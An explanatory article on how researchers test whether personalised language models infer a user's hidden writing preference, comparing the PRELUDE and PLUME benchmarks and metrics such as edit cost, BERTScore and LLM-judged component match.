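# Testing whether a personalised language model has found a user's true preference

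## What does it mean for a model to match a user's true preference?

A personalised language model adapts its writing to the person it writes for. It may work from notes about that person, texts they have written, or corrections they make to its drafts. It is hard to check whether this works, because only the user knows what they wanted. Some researchers therefore write down a preference, withhold it from the model, and have a second language model play a user who holds it. They can then compare the preference the model learned with the one they wrote down.

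Suppose a user wants news summaries for young children but never says so. They paste in an article about a vote on the national budget, ask for a summary and get a decent paragraph for adults. They break up the long sentences, turn the vote into a small story and add a question for the listener. The next day, they paste in another article and have to correct the summary again. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) gave this preference to the simulated user of their PRELUDE benchmark. Its full wording was "targeted to young children, storytelling, short sentences, playful language, interactive, positive".

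The agent is the language model under test. The hidden preference is what the user wants from the text. The researcher knows this preference, but the agent does not. The inferred preference is the agent's own description of what the user wants, such as a line it saves after each correction and reads before the next task. The output is the summary the agent writes.

"The model matched the user's preference" can mean either that the inferred preference agrees with the hidden preference or that the output fits the hidden preference. Either claim can be true without the other, so four combinations are possible.

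| | The text fits | The text does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference identified** | The agent's note reads "stories for young children, short sentences". Its budget summary tells of a town deciding how to share out its money. | The note is the same, but the summary keeps the phrase "fiscal consolidation" and runs to forty-word sentences. |
| **Preference not identified** | The note reads "likes brief, cheerful texts". The article is about a penguin chick at a zoo, and the summary happens to be one that a five-year-old would enjoy. | The note is again "likes brief, cheerful texts". The article is about the budget, and the summary is two upbeat, dense sentences for a busy adult. |

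The top right cell is possible because a model can know what someone wants without having the skill to write it. Gao and colleagues ran an oracle, an agent that received the true preference at the start of every task. Over 200 summaries, the simulated user's edits still came to 6,573 tokens (word pieces), compared with 48,269 for an agent that learned nothing. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the amount of editing that remained is specific to that model. Gao and colleagues allow that some edits may remain because the agent is bad at applying a correct preference or because the user's edits stray from it.

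The bottom left cell represents accidental success. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) observed this in *APM*, a benchmark that randomly assigns style preferences to simulated users. A model with no information about the user sometimes produced what that user preferred.

PRELUDE assumes that an agent that correctly infers the hidden preference will produce text that needs the fewest possible edits. It does not follow that an agent whose text needs few edits has inferred the preference. Anyone who treats good outputs as proof of understanding is relying on this unstated converse.

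In practice both claims can be true to different degrees. Gao and colleagues print some of the descriptions that their agent wrote for the children's news case. In round 22 the agent described a fairy-tale style with rhetorical questions and simplified language. By round 192 the description was "Simplified and playful storytelling language", which covers the storytelling and playfulness but leaves out the short sentences and the children. An agent can also identify a preference without describing it. If it only imitates earlier examples, the evidence has to come from whether it keeps writing for children when the articles no longer resemble the ones it has seen.

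### When the task changes

The agent with the right note and the agent with the wrong one may write nearly the same summary of the penguin article, and a user who reads only that summary has no reason to care which agent wrote it. Their summaries of the budget article should differ more. Writing for "young children" means explaining what a parliament is, dropping the percentages and finding a comparison with something a child has handled, none of which "brief and cheerful" requires. The difference is larger still for a report on an earthquake, where one note calls for care about frightening details and the other for an upbeat tone.

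A user's preference can also change with the kind of document. PRELUDE's simulated user wants children's stories from news articles, bullet points from encyclopedia pages and a question-and-answer format from film reviews, but the agent is never told which kind of document it has. Two of the agents that Gao and colleagues tested inferred a single preference from past edits and applied it to everything. On summaries, both needed more edits than an agent that learned nothing. The agent that kept revising its description needed 57,915 tokens of edits, and the one that fixed its description after an initial phase needed 65,218, though this second figure varied widely over three runs. The correct preference was the closest match to their descriptions in 22% to 23% of rounds, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a wrong preference pushes the model to specialise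 in the wrong direction, which takes more editing to correct than a generic text. On emails, the same two agents did somewhat better than the agent that learned nothing, so a misidentified preference is not always harmful, and its effect depends on which task comes next.

A user can read a written preference and correct it. But when a model's text suits the user by accident, any written preference behind it is wrong, and the user has no reason to check it.

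### What common evaluations leave out

Most evaluations of language models record only whether people or automatic scores favour the output, so they distinguish the columns of the table but not its rows. Finer classifications can have the same limit. *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (2026) also sorts answers into four kinds, but by whether they are factually correct and whether they agree with the user's preferences. It counts an answer that meets both conditions as personalisation, so the lucky penguin summary would pass.

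Another problem with ratings from the public is that they are usually reported as an average. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site combines the votes into a single leaderboard. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested how well such a pooled ranking represents the individual voters. They used an early release of the site's data, which contains 33,000 conversations with 20 models from April to June 2023 (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, 2023). Of the 13,383 users in the data, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models separately for each of these users and correlated each personal ranking with the overall one, counting only the models that person had judged. A correlation of 1 means the two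 rankings are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

They computed the rankings in two ways. The Elo system, which comes from chess, shifts the ratings of two models a little after every vote. The Bradley-Terry model fits one strength per model to all the votes together, so that the chance of model A beating model B equals A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The results differ a great deal:

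| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval of the mean | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Range across the 115 users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |

Under Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is almost no guide to most people's own rankings, and they take the gap between the columns as a sign that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste.

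That reading is probably too strong. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs, and the average user in the sample had entered 59 different queries, so most users never compared most pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit can give an extreme strength to a model that won its only two contests. This noise pulls a correlation towards zero even where tastes agree, and it would also explain why two standard methods give such different results from the same votes. Ranking the models twice for each user, once from each half of their votes, would show how much of the gap is noise.

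Some of it does seem to be taste. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' ratings of the models from the topics and style of their queries, and cut the error by 35% (Elo) and 12% (Bradley-Terry) compared with predicting the average for everyone. But they measured this on 18 users and chose the predictor's design by its score on the same 18, which overstates the improvement.

There is usually little data on each user. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that the January 2024 Arena data held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, avoid this problem by not estimating any individual's ranking. They used 115,396 Arena votes cast in 2024 and 2025 to estimate how widely tastes vary across the population,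 then simulated users from that distribution. For 53% of these users, the best of ten models was different from the best for the average user. They also estimated that an answer with a table wins 54% of the time with the average user, yet 42% of users would prefer the answer without it. Because they treat every vote as independent, some of the estimated variation may come from one person wanting different things on different days. Even so, these results are better evidence than the figure of 0.04 that averages obscure differences between individuals. Language accounts for some of these differences. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), Arena votes agree far more when grouped by the language of the conversation.

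A perfect ranking of the models for every user would show which model's outputs the user in the children's case likes best, but not whether any of the models had inferred that the summaries were for children.

Replacing the voters with an LLM judge, a language model that scores how personal an answer is, leaves the same problem. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. The judge still scored its answers higher than those the same model wrote without the instruction. In their view, such evaluations mix the ability to infer what a user wants with the ability to write what judges like in general.

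The other common method compares the output with something the user wrote. *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025) finds that most earlier work on personalised text does this, by scoring how similar the generated text is to a human-written reference. *PREF* (2025) objects that such scores don't take into account who the answer is for. If the reference is the user's own penguin story, a summary for adults will still score points for mentioning the same penguin, zoo and date.

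A better similarity score would help with that, but not with the deeper problem that a reference text doesn't state the preference behind it. Short sentences in an old summary could mean that it was written for children, that its reader was learning the language, or that the writer was in a hurry. A person's own writing also isn't always what they want to receive. In an experiment reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version of it. In 63% of 4,503 cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own, and about half of those who did said that it reflected their opinion better.

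### What "true" means here

The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) notes that only the target user can judge accurately whether a text meets their preferences. Tests with a hidden preference avoid this problem by stipulating the true preference. The researcher writes it down and instructs the simulated user to act on it. The researcher can then compare the agent's description with the original wording and check the output for short sentences, playful language and so on. Gao and colleagues devised that preference for a scenario in which someone introduces political news to children. The drawback is that GPT-4 played this person, so nobody in the test wanted the summaries.

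It is doubtful that a sentence of this kind always exists for real people. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of situations in which they might want help with drafting. Participants said urgency mattered most to them, but it had no predictive power in their 750 choices, where the effort of composing the text mattered most. A researcher who treated the self-reports as the true preference would have marked a model wrong for correctly predicting participants' choices.

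Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a milder version of this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They studied 1,396 people who first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, then scored answers from 21 models. People who called a quality important did not reliably give higher scores to texts with more of it, as measured by features such as the density of names and numbers. They did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality, so their stated priorities had some connection to their scores. The feature most strongly tied to the scores was length, which the survey had not mentioned. Concrete complaints were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. This is some support for learning from corrections, as the agent in the children's case has to.

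A stipulated preference, by contrast, is complete and in words from the start, and it stays the same unless the researcher changes it. But the early evidence is mixed on whether a simulated user given such a preference behaves as a person would. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four models, and GPT-4o played each of those people in the same experiment. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the models, but on individual judgements it agreed with the people far less than they agreed with themselves.

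## How do researchers build a writing task with a hidden but known preference?

An agent can work out a hidden preference only if the simulated user's behaviour contains clues to it. In PRELUDE (preference learning from user's direct edits), the clues are the user's corrections to the agent's drafts. The test runs for 200 rounds, each with the same five steps, which Gao and colleagues illustrate in their conference slides with an article about farming.

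1. The document arrives. The user gives the agent the article and asks for a summary.
2. The agent infers a preference. It can consult its record of earlier rounds, which holds each document, the agent's draft and the user's corrected version. In round 1 the record is empty.
3. The agent writes. In the slides it produces a paragraph of three sentences about what farming is, where it began and how it allowed the population to grow.
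4. The user edits. This user wants bullet points, and turns the three sentences into three clipped bullets.
5. The program records the edit cost, which is the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. If the user changes nothing, the cost is zero.

The agent adds the corrected version to its record, and the next document arrives. There is no separate training phase, so the agent is scored on the same rounds it learns from. Its score is the total amount of editing over all 200 rounds, so an agent that learns slowly scores worse because of its early mistakes. The language model itself stays fixed, and only the text in its prompt changes. Gao and colleagues chose this because retraining a model for every user would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before release.

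### Five preferences and the documents that trigger them

The simulated user has five preferences for summaries, one for each source of documents. Gao and colleagues designed each preference for a situation where someone could plausibly want that kind of summary.

| Source of the document | Hidden preference | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| News article | targeted to young children, storytelling, short sentences, playful language, interactive, positive | Telling children about political news |
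| Post on Reddit, a discussion site | second person narrative, brief, show emotions, invoke personal reflection, immersive | Developing a character for a story |
| Wikipedia page | bullet points, parallel structure, brief | Taking notes |
| Abstract of a scientific paper | tweet style, simple English, inquisitive, skillful foreshadowing, with emojis | Promoting the paper |
| Film review | question answering style, direct, concise | Getting the main opinions quickly |

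In a parallel task, the agent writes emails from notes. The notes come from four sources, each with its own writing preference. An email about a personal problem, for example, should be informal, conversational and short, and have no closing line.

The program draws the same number of documents from each source (40 for summaries) and shuffles them, so a film review may follow a news article. The simulated user has access to each document's source. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the true preference in a round is F(d), where d is the source and F is the lookup in the table above. The agent has access to neither d nor F.

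Researchers withhold the source because what people want depends on the situation. Someone who writes informally to their family may write formally to a colleague, and an assistant usually isn't told which situation it is in. The agent therefore has to recognise that today's article resembles earlier ones that the user turned into children's stories, and understand what the user was doing to those. If it fails at either step, it writes the wrong kind of summary, and the edit cost alone doesn't show which step failed.

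CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues published with PRELUDE, handles the two problems separately. It converts each document into a list of numbers so that similar documents get similar lists. For each new document, it looks up the one or five most similar past documents and reuses the preferences it recorded for them. When it looked up a single document in the summary task, that document came from the same source as the new one 72% or 82% of the time, depending on the converter. Some errors are easy to understand, such as when the topic of a Wikipedia page leads CIPHER to past film reviews.

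In the email task, the documents CIPHER looked up came from the right source only 25% to 27% of the time, about what random picking among four sources would give. Yet the best version of CIPHER still reduced editing by 73% compared with an agent that learned nothing. This should not be possible if the four situations called for different emails, so the four preferences probably had so much in common that a note about one helped with the others.

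Tying each preference to a source is also a simplification. News articles aren't inherently suitable for children, and a real parent might want an encyclopedia page on volcanoes retold in the same way. PRELUDE uses the type of document as a stand-in for the user's purpose so that an agent seeing only the document has a chance of inferring the preference.

### A user who first accepts or rejects

GPT-4 plays the user in two stages. An acceptance prompt gives it the article, the agent's summary and the hidden preference, and asks for a yes or no answer on whether the summary is good for a person who would love that style. If the answer is yes, the summary is left unchanged and the cost is zero. If the answer is no, an editing prompt asks GPT-4 to revise the summary to meet "your style", followed by the hidden preference.

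Gao and colleagues introduced the acceptance stage because GPT-4 always made an edit when asked directly for one, even if the text already satisfied the preference. A request to revise a text implies that it needs revising, and a model trained to follow instructions will find something to change. Without the acceptance stage, the agent would have been penalised for perfect summaries and would have tried to infer preferences from edits that expressed none.

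The problem also occurs with GPT-4o. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, used the same two stages with GPT-4o as the user, on 20 Wikipedia articles and four target audiences. When they left out the acceptance stage, the simulated user rewrote too readily and all the agents' scores got worse.

An acceptance, though, shows the agent only that the text was good enough, not why. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER saves the preference it has just used as the correct one for that document. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because a model that has to explain an edit that never happened will infer that the user has no preferences. But the rule can also save a wrong preference that happened to produce an acceptable text. If the user accepts a cheerful summary about a penguin, CIPHER saves "likes brief, cheerful texts"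 as correct and may retrieve it for the next animal story.

### The diamond heist

Gao and colleagues give an example of the user's edits for each of the five preferences. The news example uses an article about a $2 million diamond robbery at a New York jeweller's. The agent, which had no preference to work from, summarised the article in six sentences. The summary covers the arrest of the suspected gunman in Maryland, the injury of the shop owner's elderly father, the capture of an accomplice who was a friend of the owner, the parade taking place at the time, the theft of jewels and 20 luxury watches, and the upcoming court hearing.

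GPT-4, acting as the user, rejected this and wrote a fairy tale that begins "Once upon a time in the big, bustling city of New York". The shop is now a treasure chest full of sparkling diamonds, and two "not-so-nice men" think they can take the treasures without asking. They tiptoe in while everyone is watching the parade. The narrator then exclaims "oh no!" because they have hurt the owner's dear old dad, "which wasn't very kind at all".

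The user keeps almost none of the agent's wording, so the edit cost is about the same as if they had thrown the draft away. The storytelling, playful language and young audience are obvious in the children's version, but other components of the preference are harder to find. The only interactive touch in the part that Gao and colleagues print is a remark that the diamonds could make "your eyes" twinkle. The sentences are not short either: the first six average 19 words, and the opening one has 33, while the six sentences of the plain summary average 17.

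Gao and colleagues found that when CIPHER failed on summaries, it most often missed the component "brief" or "short sentences". They count this as a failure of the agent, but the diamond heist example suggests that the simulated user may be partly to blame, since no agent could have learned from that edit that the user likes short sentences. An agent can learn only the parts of the instruction that the user acts on, even though the researcher knows the whole instruction.

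The edit also changes the facts. In the plain summary, the gunman is a suspect and the father is injured as a result of the robbery, with no mention of how or whether anyone intended it. In the children's version, the two men are guilty and hurt the father "accidentally". The editing prompt that Gao and colleagues print contains the summary but not the article, so GPT-4 may have had no way to check these details. The word "positive" in the preference probably caused some of the softening. An agent that compares the two versions has to distinguish the changes in style from the invented details and learn only from the style.

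### Three objections to PRELUDE

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, examined PRELUDE before building their own benchmark. They objected, among other things, that some components of its preferences are vague and others describe what a language model does anyway. For example, it is hard to say what "skillful foreshadowing" would look like in a tweet about a scientific paper, so neither the user nor a judge can apply that component reliably. The preference for emails about paper reviews includes "clear", but an agent that knows nothing about the user will usually write a clear email.

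The preferences also overlap. According to Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, "short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five sets for summaries. An agent that learns only to keep things short will improve in most rounds without distinguishing between preferences. The sets also differ in the number of components they contain. They contrast the six for news articles with the single one for film reviews, "question answering style".

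These last two complaints are not quite consistent. The overlap in four of five sets requires the film-review preference to include "concise", as it does in Gao and colleagues' main table. The single-component version appears in their slides and in their list of learned preferences. The point about inequality holds whichever version is right, since three components are only half of six. But anyone who compares results on PRELUDE should check which wording the simulated user received.

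Another objection is that the user must answer yes or no, and it is unclear which answer is right when a text follows only some components of the preference. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that a text which meets 65% of the preference can get the same "yes" as one which meets all of it. Neither text is then penalised, so the agent gains nothing by improving on the first, and the benchmark can't distinguish a good method from an excellent one.

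They also object that the user's edits carry over the agent's mistakes, giving the example of a summary of the encyclopedia article on hot dogs. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the user likes a question-and-answer format. It writes four questions and answers about what a hot dog is, how people prepare it, where it comes from and where it is most popular. The user's true preference is a style for young children, so the user rejects the text and edits it.

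The edited version uses childlike vocabulary. The hot dog is now "a yummy snack" in a soft bun, and the toppings are "fun stuff". But it keeps all four questions in the same order, with simpler wording. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the model summarise the article for young children without showing it a draft, it wrote two ordinary paragraphs with no questions, so the question format in the edited text had come from the agent.

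The agent now infers the user's preferences from the correction. The user changed the vocabulary but kept the question-and-answer format, just as a user who liked that format would. The correction was supposed to reveal that the agent was wrong about the format, but it didn't, so the agent will probably use the same format next time.

How serious this is depends on how often it happens, and one constructed example isn't enough to estimate that. The diamond heist suggests that it varies with the preference. There the user had six components to satisfy, including storytelling, and abandoned the draft's structure completely. In the hot dog case the preference was only about the audience, and the user had no reason to remove the list of questions and answers because that format can suit children well. The hot dog example still shows that a format the user will accept may differ from the one they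 would have chosen. Gröner and Chiou describe this as a form of anchoring, in which people settle for an acceptable result that takes little effort, and they suspect that it affects human editors more than simulated ones.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues don't think hiding the source is a bad test, but they consider recognising the context a separate skill from inferring a preference, and they would rather measure one at a time.

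### PLUME's answer

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) introduced PLUME, short for "preference learning from user memos and emails". PLUME keeps PRELUDE's two tasks and document sources but changes most of the rest. GPT-4o now plays the user. The user and the agent each summarise the same document, and the agent uses whatever preference it has inferred so far. The user no longer sees the agent's text. Afterwards, the agent compares the two summaries and revises its description of the user.

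This removes both the acceptance stage and the anchoring. The agent can learn from every round unless its text exactly matches the user's, and a wrong format in its draft can't get into the user's text. In the hot dog case, the agent would see the user's two plain paragraphs beside its own list of questions and would have good reason to drop that format.

PLUME also treats each source as a different user and tells the agent which user it is writing for, so it needs far fewer rounds. In the 2025 experiments, the agent saw five texts from each user, whereas PRELUDE supplies 40 documents per source. Researchers can hide the source again if they want to test whether the agent recognises the context.

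For the preferences, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues set four rules. Every set has the same number of components. Within a task, the sets share a common structure. The components should be independent of each other as far as possible, without overlaps such as archaic language combined with the style of old radio, or contradictions such as emojis combined with a formal tone. And no component should describe what a model does by default, so that a text written without any preference gets a low score. The resulting sets for summaries all combine a structure, a literary device, a habit of wording or punctuation, and a genre:

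| Source | Structure | Device | Wording | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | step by step | a simile | "&" for "and" | children's book |
| Reddit post | headers and sub-headers | rhetorical questions | capitals for emphasis | tweet |
| Wikipedia page | rhyme | modern slang | semicolons | screenplay |
| Paper abstract | question and answer | personification | archaic language | podcast |
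| Film review | stream of consciousness | onomatopoeia | imagery | old-time radio |

The rule about default behaviour had its largest effect on emails. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how clearly the texts showed each component of the true preference, on a scale from −2 for a clear contradiction to +2 for a clear match. They did this for a no-preference baseline, which is an agent without any information about the user, and for an oracle:

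| | No-preference baseline | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PRELUDE emails | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| PLUME emails | −0.91 | 1.95 |
| PRELUDE summaries | −0.74 | 1.62 |
| PLUME summaries | −1.09 | 1.71 |

In PRELUDE's email task, an agent that knew nothing about the user's preferences already scored close to the top, so learning them could improve the score only a little. This also helps explain how CIPHER could do well on emails while looking up the wrong situations. For summaries, the old preferences were already far from the models' default behaviour, and the new ones increase that distance only a little. The PLUME figures are averages over four models that were current at the time, including GPT-4o. Default behaviour changes between model generations, so a researcher who reuses these preferences with a newer model should measure the baseline again.

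#### The old and the new children's preference

Most of the six components in PRELUDE's preference for news articles follow from the first. Someone who knows a text is for young children will guess that it should be playful, positive and told as a story in short sentences. PLUME shortens nearly all of this to "children's book" and adds three requirements unrelated to children. Under the new preference, the diamond heist might begin: "First, the parade came down the street & everybody looked the other way. Next, two men crept into the shop, quiet as mice."

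The new set is a better test of whether the agent learns from evidence. A model can predict "short sentences" from "young children" because of its training, before this user has shown any sign of wanting them. It can't predict a preference for ampersands this way, so if one appears in the agent's description, it must have come from the user's texts. Ampersands are also easy to check for, whereas two judges may disagree about whether a story is "interactive".

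This design makes the task less realistic. Someone who reads to a five-year-old is unlikely to insist on ampersands. The parts of a real preference tend to be related, so an assistant that infers the likely rest from one part is doing something useful, but PLUME gives it little opportunity to do so. The user's texts are also more emphatic and regular than a real person's would be, because the prompt tells GPT-4o to "heavily emphasize" its preferences.

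The four components are also not equal in scope. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues list some of the descriptions that an agent arrived at for this user, and match three of them to "children's book": a whimsical style with childlike imagery, a hopeful and conversational tone, and a closing lesson about support and teamwork. The genre combines several smaller preferences, while the ampersand is a single habit, yet each counts as one of the four components. An agent could get the steps, the simile and the ampersands right, which is three of the four, without identifying the children's-book genre.

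*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) nevertheless uses PLUME's documents and preferences, though without hiding the preferences, to test whether adjusting a model's internal activity can impose a style on it.

### What is lost without editing

People who use a writing assistant correct its drafts because they need the text. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), who include two of PRELUDE's creators, regard this as the main attraction of edits. Ordinary use produces the feedback for free, and users have a stake in getting it right, whereas annotators who compare pairs of answers must be paid and checked. A single edit also provides three kinds of information. The corrected text is an example to imitate, the two versions together show that the user prefers the correction to the draft, and the amount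 of editing measures how far off the draft was.

PLUME's user supplies the example but never reacts to the agent's draft, so the agent can't tell which of its sentences the user would have left unchanged. PLUME also has no measure of the work the agent saves, because the user always does all of it. Gröner and Chiou note that asking people to write every summary from scratch would probably make an assistant worse to use, and a user who has already written a summary has little need for the agent's.

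Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that people write many texts without an assistant, which a method that learns only from edits ignores. Sent emails are a realistic source of the kind of evidence that PLUME provides. It is less clear where an assistant would find news stories that its user has already retold for children.

Dropping the edits also made edit cost a poor measure of how well an agent knew the preference. Two people with the same preference who start from a blank page will choose different words, so the distance between their texts is weak evidence of whether they wanted the same thing. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this by giving agents different subsets of a true preference, from none of it to all of it, and correlating how well each agent knew the preference with the quality of its texts. In PRELUDE, agents that knew the preference better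 tended to need fewer edits, with a correlation of −0.43. In a version of PRELUDE without editing, the correlation shrank to −0.09. PLUME therefore uses LLM judges for its main scores.

Most of PLUME's improvement over PRELUDE seems to come from its better preference sets. In the same experiment, when an LLM judge rated both the preference and the text, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.42 in PRELUDE. Removing the editing raised it only to 0.46, but in PLUME, which also has the new preferences, it was 0.73. A benchmark could adopt these preference sets and still let the user edit.

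Such a benchmark would still have the hot dog problem, but Misra and colleagues allow for users whose edits improve a draft yet leave it far from their ideal. An agent that imitates the edited hot dog text will copy the questions and answers. An agent that learns only that the user prefers the edited text to the draft will pick up the simpler vocabulary but learn nothing about the format, because both texts share it. Their theory requires something weaker than ideal edits. For any two texts A and B, the chance that the user changes A into B, divided by the chance that they change B into A, must equal the ratio of their preference for B to their preference for A. A user can stay close to the draft and still satisfy this, provided they are more likely to change a text into one they prefer than the reverse. They must also have at least a small chance of turning any draft into their ideal text,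 and in the hot dog case that chance may be very small.

*Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to clinical documents, points out that PRELUDE's edits are entirely simulated and that nothing about how real users edit went into them. Its findings on clinicians' edits are also a reason not to treat every real edit as a correct example to learn from. A benchmark with realistic editing would need a simulated user who sometimes leaves a fault uncorrected or changes something for reasons unrelated to style.

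## How do you measure whether a text fits the preference?

A researcher can score the agent's draft against the preference itself or against another text, which is either the user's corrected version of the draft or one the user wrote independently. Edit cost and BERTScore are both based on comparing two texts. The component match score is based on comparing the draft directly with the preference, which is possible only because the researcher has written the preference down.

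### Edit cost

PRELUDE's edit cost is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Suppose the agent writes "The penguin chick emerged on Monday" and the user changes it to "The fluffy penguin chick hatched". If each word is one token, the distance is 4, because the user must insert "fluffy", replace "emerged" with "hatched", and delete "on" and "Monday".

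A single very long text can dominate the total over 200 rounds, so Gao and colleagues also report a normalised cost, which divides the distance by the length of the longer text. In the penguin example, the longer text has six words, so the normalised cost is 4/6, or 0.67. The maximum is 1, for a complete rewrite.

Edit cost is a rough measure of the user's work. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text, so dragging a 20-token sentence from the end of a summary to the start can count as 40 edits (20 deletions and 20 insertions), although it takes a few seconds. Finding a comparison that a five-year-old would understand may take minutes and count as only ten. Edit cost is also a rough measure of how well the text fits the preference. Replacing "fiscal consolidation" in a children's summary changes only a few tokens, but a child would not have understood the phrase.

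### BERTScore

Levenshtein distance treats "yummy" and "tasty" as no more alike than "yummy" and "parliament". BERTScore accounts for similar meaning. It uses a language model to convert each token in both texts into a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. It then finds each token's closest match in the other text, averages these similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages into one score.

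BERTScore helps when two texts say the same thing in different words. But as with other comparisons to a reference text, a shared subject also raises the score, whether or not the style is what the user wanted.

### The component match score

The component match score is the rating from −2 to +2 that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used to compare the preference sets of PRELUDE and PLUME. The LLM judge sees the agent's text and one component at a time, such as "include a simile", and has to discuss specific excerpts before choosing one of five verdicts, with 0 for "neither exhibits nor contradicts". For a preference with n components, whose verdicts are s₁ to sₙ, the score is the mean:

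component match = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The model wrote the hot dog summary without seeing a draft, and was instructed only to write for young children. The summary has five sentences about what a hot dog is, how people cook and eat it, and where it comes from. The table shows how it scores, when marked by hand, against PRELUDE's longer preference for news articles.

| Component | Evidence in the text | Score |
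|---|---|---|
| Targeted to young children | Simple facts and words such as "yummy" | +2 |
| Storytelling | A list of facts, with no characters or plot | −1 |
| Short sentences | An average of 18 words | −1 |
| Playful language | "Super popular", but no jokes or wordplay | +1 |
| Interactive | Addresses the reader as "you", but asks nothing | 0 |
| Positive | Cheerful throughout | +2 |

The total is 3, so the component match score is 3/6, or 0.5. Several of these verdicts are debatable, and a judge who gave 0 for storytelling and +1 for interactivity would get 0.83. For a user who wanted only a text for young children, the same summary would score 2.

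It is also unclear how to score a missing feature. PLUME's version of the children's preference asks for a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands and the style of a children's book. The hot dog summary has no steps and no simile, which a judge could treat either as contradicting the preference or as neither exhibiting nor contradicting it. Suppose the judge gives −2 for the ampersands, because the text writes out "and", and +1 for the children's book style. If the missing simile and steps count as 0, the summary scores −0.25. If they count as clear contradictions, at −2 each, it scores −1.25. PLUME's judge probably tends to count missing features as contradictions, since summaries written without any preference averaged −1.09. A negative score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did the opposite of what the user wanted.

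The judge's prompt contains the summary but not the source article, so the score measures only style. A summary with invented facts could get +2 on every component if it matched the preferred style, so the facts need a separate check.

### Two haikus and a sentence

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use three texts about hot dogs to show why they stopped relying on edit distance. They asked GPT-4o twice, with the same instruction, to summarise the encyclopedia article as a haiku. Haiku A begins "A sausage in bun", and haiku B begins "Grilled or steamed sausage". They then asked for a single short sentence and got a plain definition with a list of toppings. The last column below gives the score of each text in the pair for the component "use a haiku".

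| Pair | Edit distance | Normalised | BERTScore | Component match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku A and haiku B | 17 | 0.85 | 0.27 | +2 and +2 |
| Haiku A and the sentence | 16 | 0.76 | 0.20 | +2 and −2 |
| Haiku B and the sentence | 17 | 0.81 | 0.10 | +2 and −2 |

Haiku A is closer in edit distance to the plain sentence than to the other haiku, even after normalising. A gap of one token in one example means little by itself. The larger problem is that the texts are only about 20 tokens long, so all three distances are close to the maximum. When two texts share almost no wording, edit distance can't show whether they share a style. BERTScore puts the two haikus closest together, but only by a small margin. The judge separates the haikus from the sentence completely, but a haiku is easy to recognise, and "playful language" would be a harder test.

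The example applies more to PLUME than to PRELUDE, where the user's text shares wording with the agent's draft unless the user discards the draft.

### Do agents that know more of the preference score better?

A good measure of fit should give higher scores to agents that know more about what the user wants. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this by giving agents every possible subset of a true preference's components. A PLUME preference has four components, so it produced 16 agents, and each agent did its task with five random seeds.

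Preference accuracy and preference similarity measure an agent's knowledge by comparing its description of the preference with the true one. The Pearson correlation between this knowledge and the quality of the agent's texts is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For edit distance, the correlation should be negative, because better knowledge should mean fewer edits. The table covers summaries and emails together.

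| Measure of the text | Measure of the preference | PRELUDE | PRELUDE without editing | PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Accuracy | −0.43 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Edit distance | Similarity | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Normalised edit distance | Similarity | −0.42 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| Component match | Accuracy | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Component match | Similarity | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Edit distance is a less reliable measure when the user writes from scratch. Normalising it partly corrects this, so some of the noise came from differences in length. In PLUME, component match and preference similarity have the strongest correlation of any pair, at 0.73.

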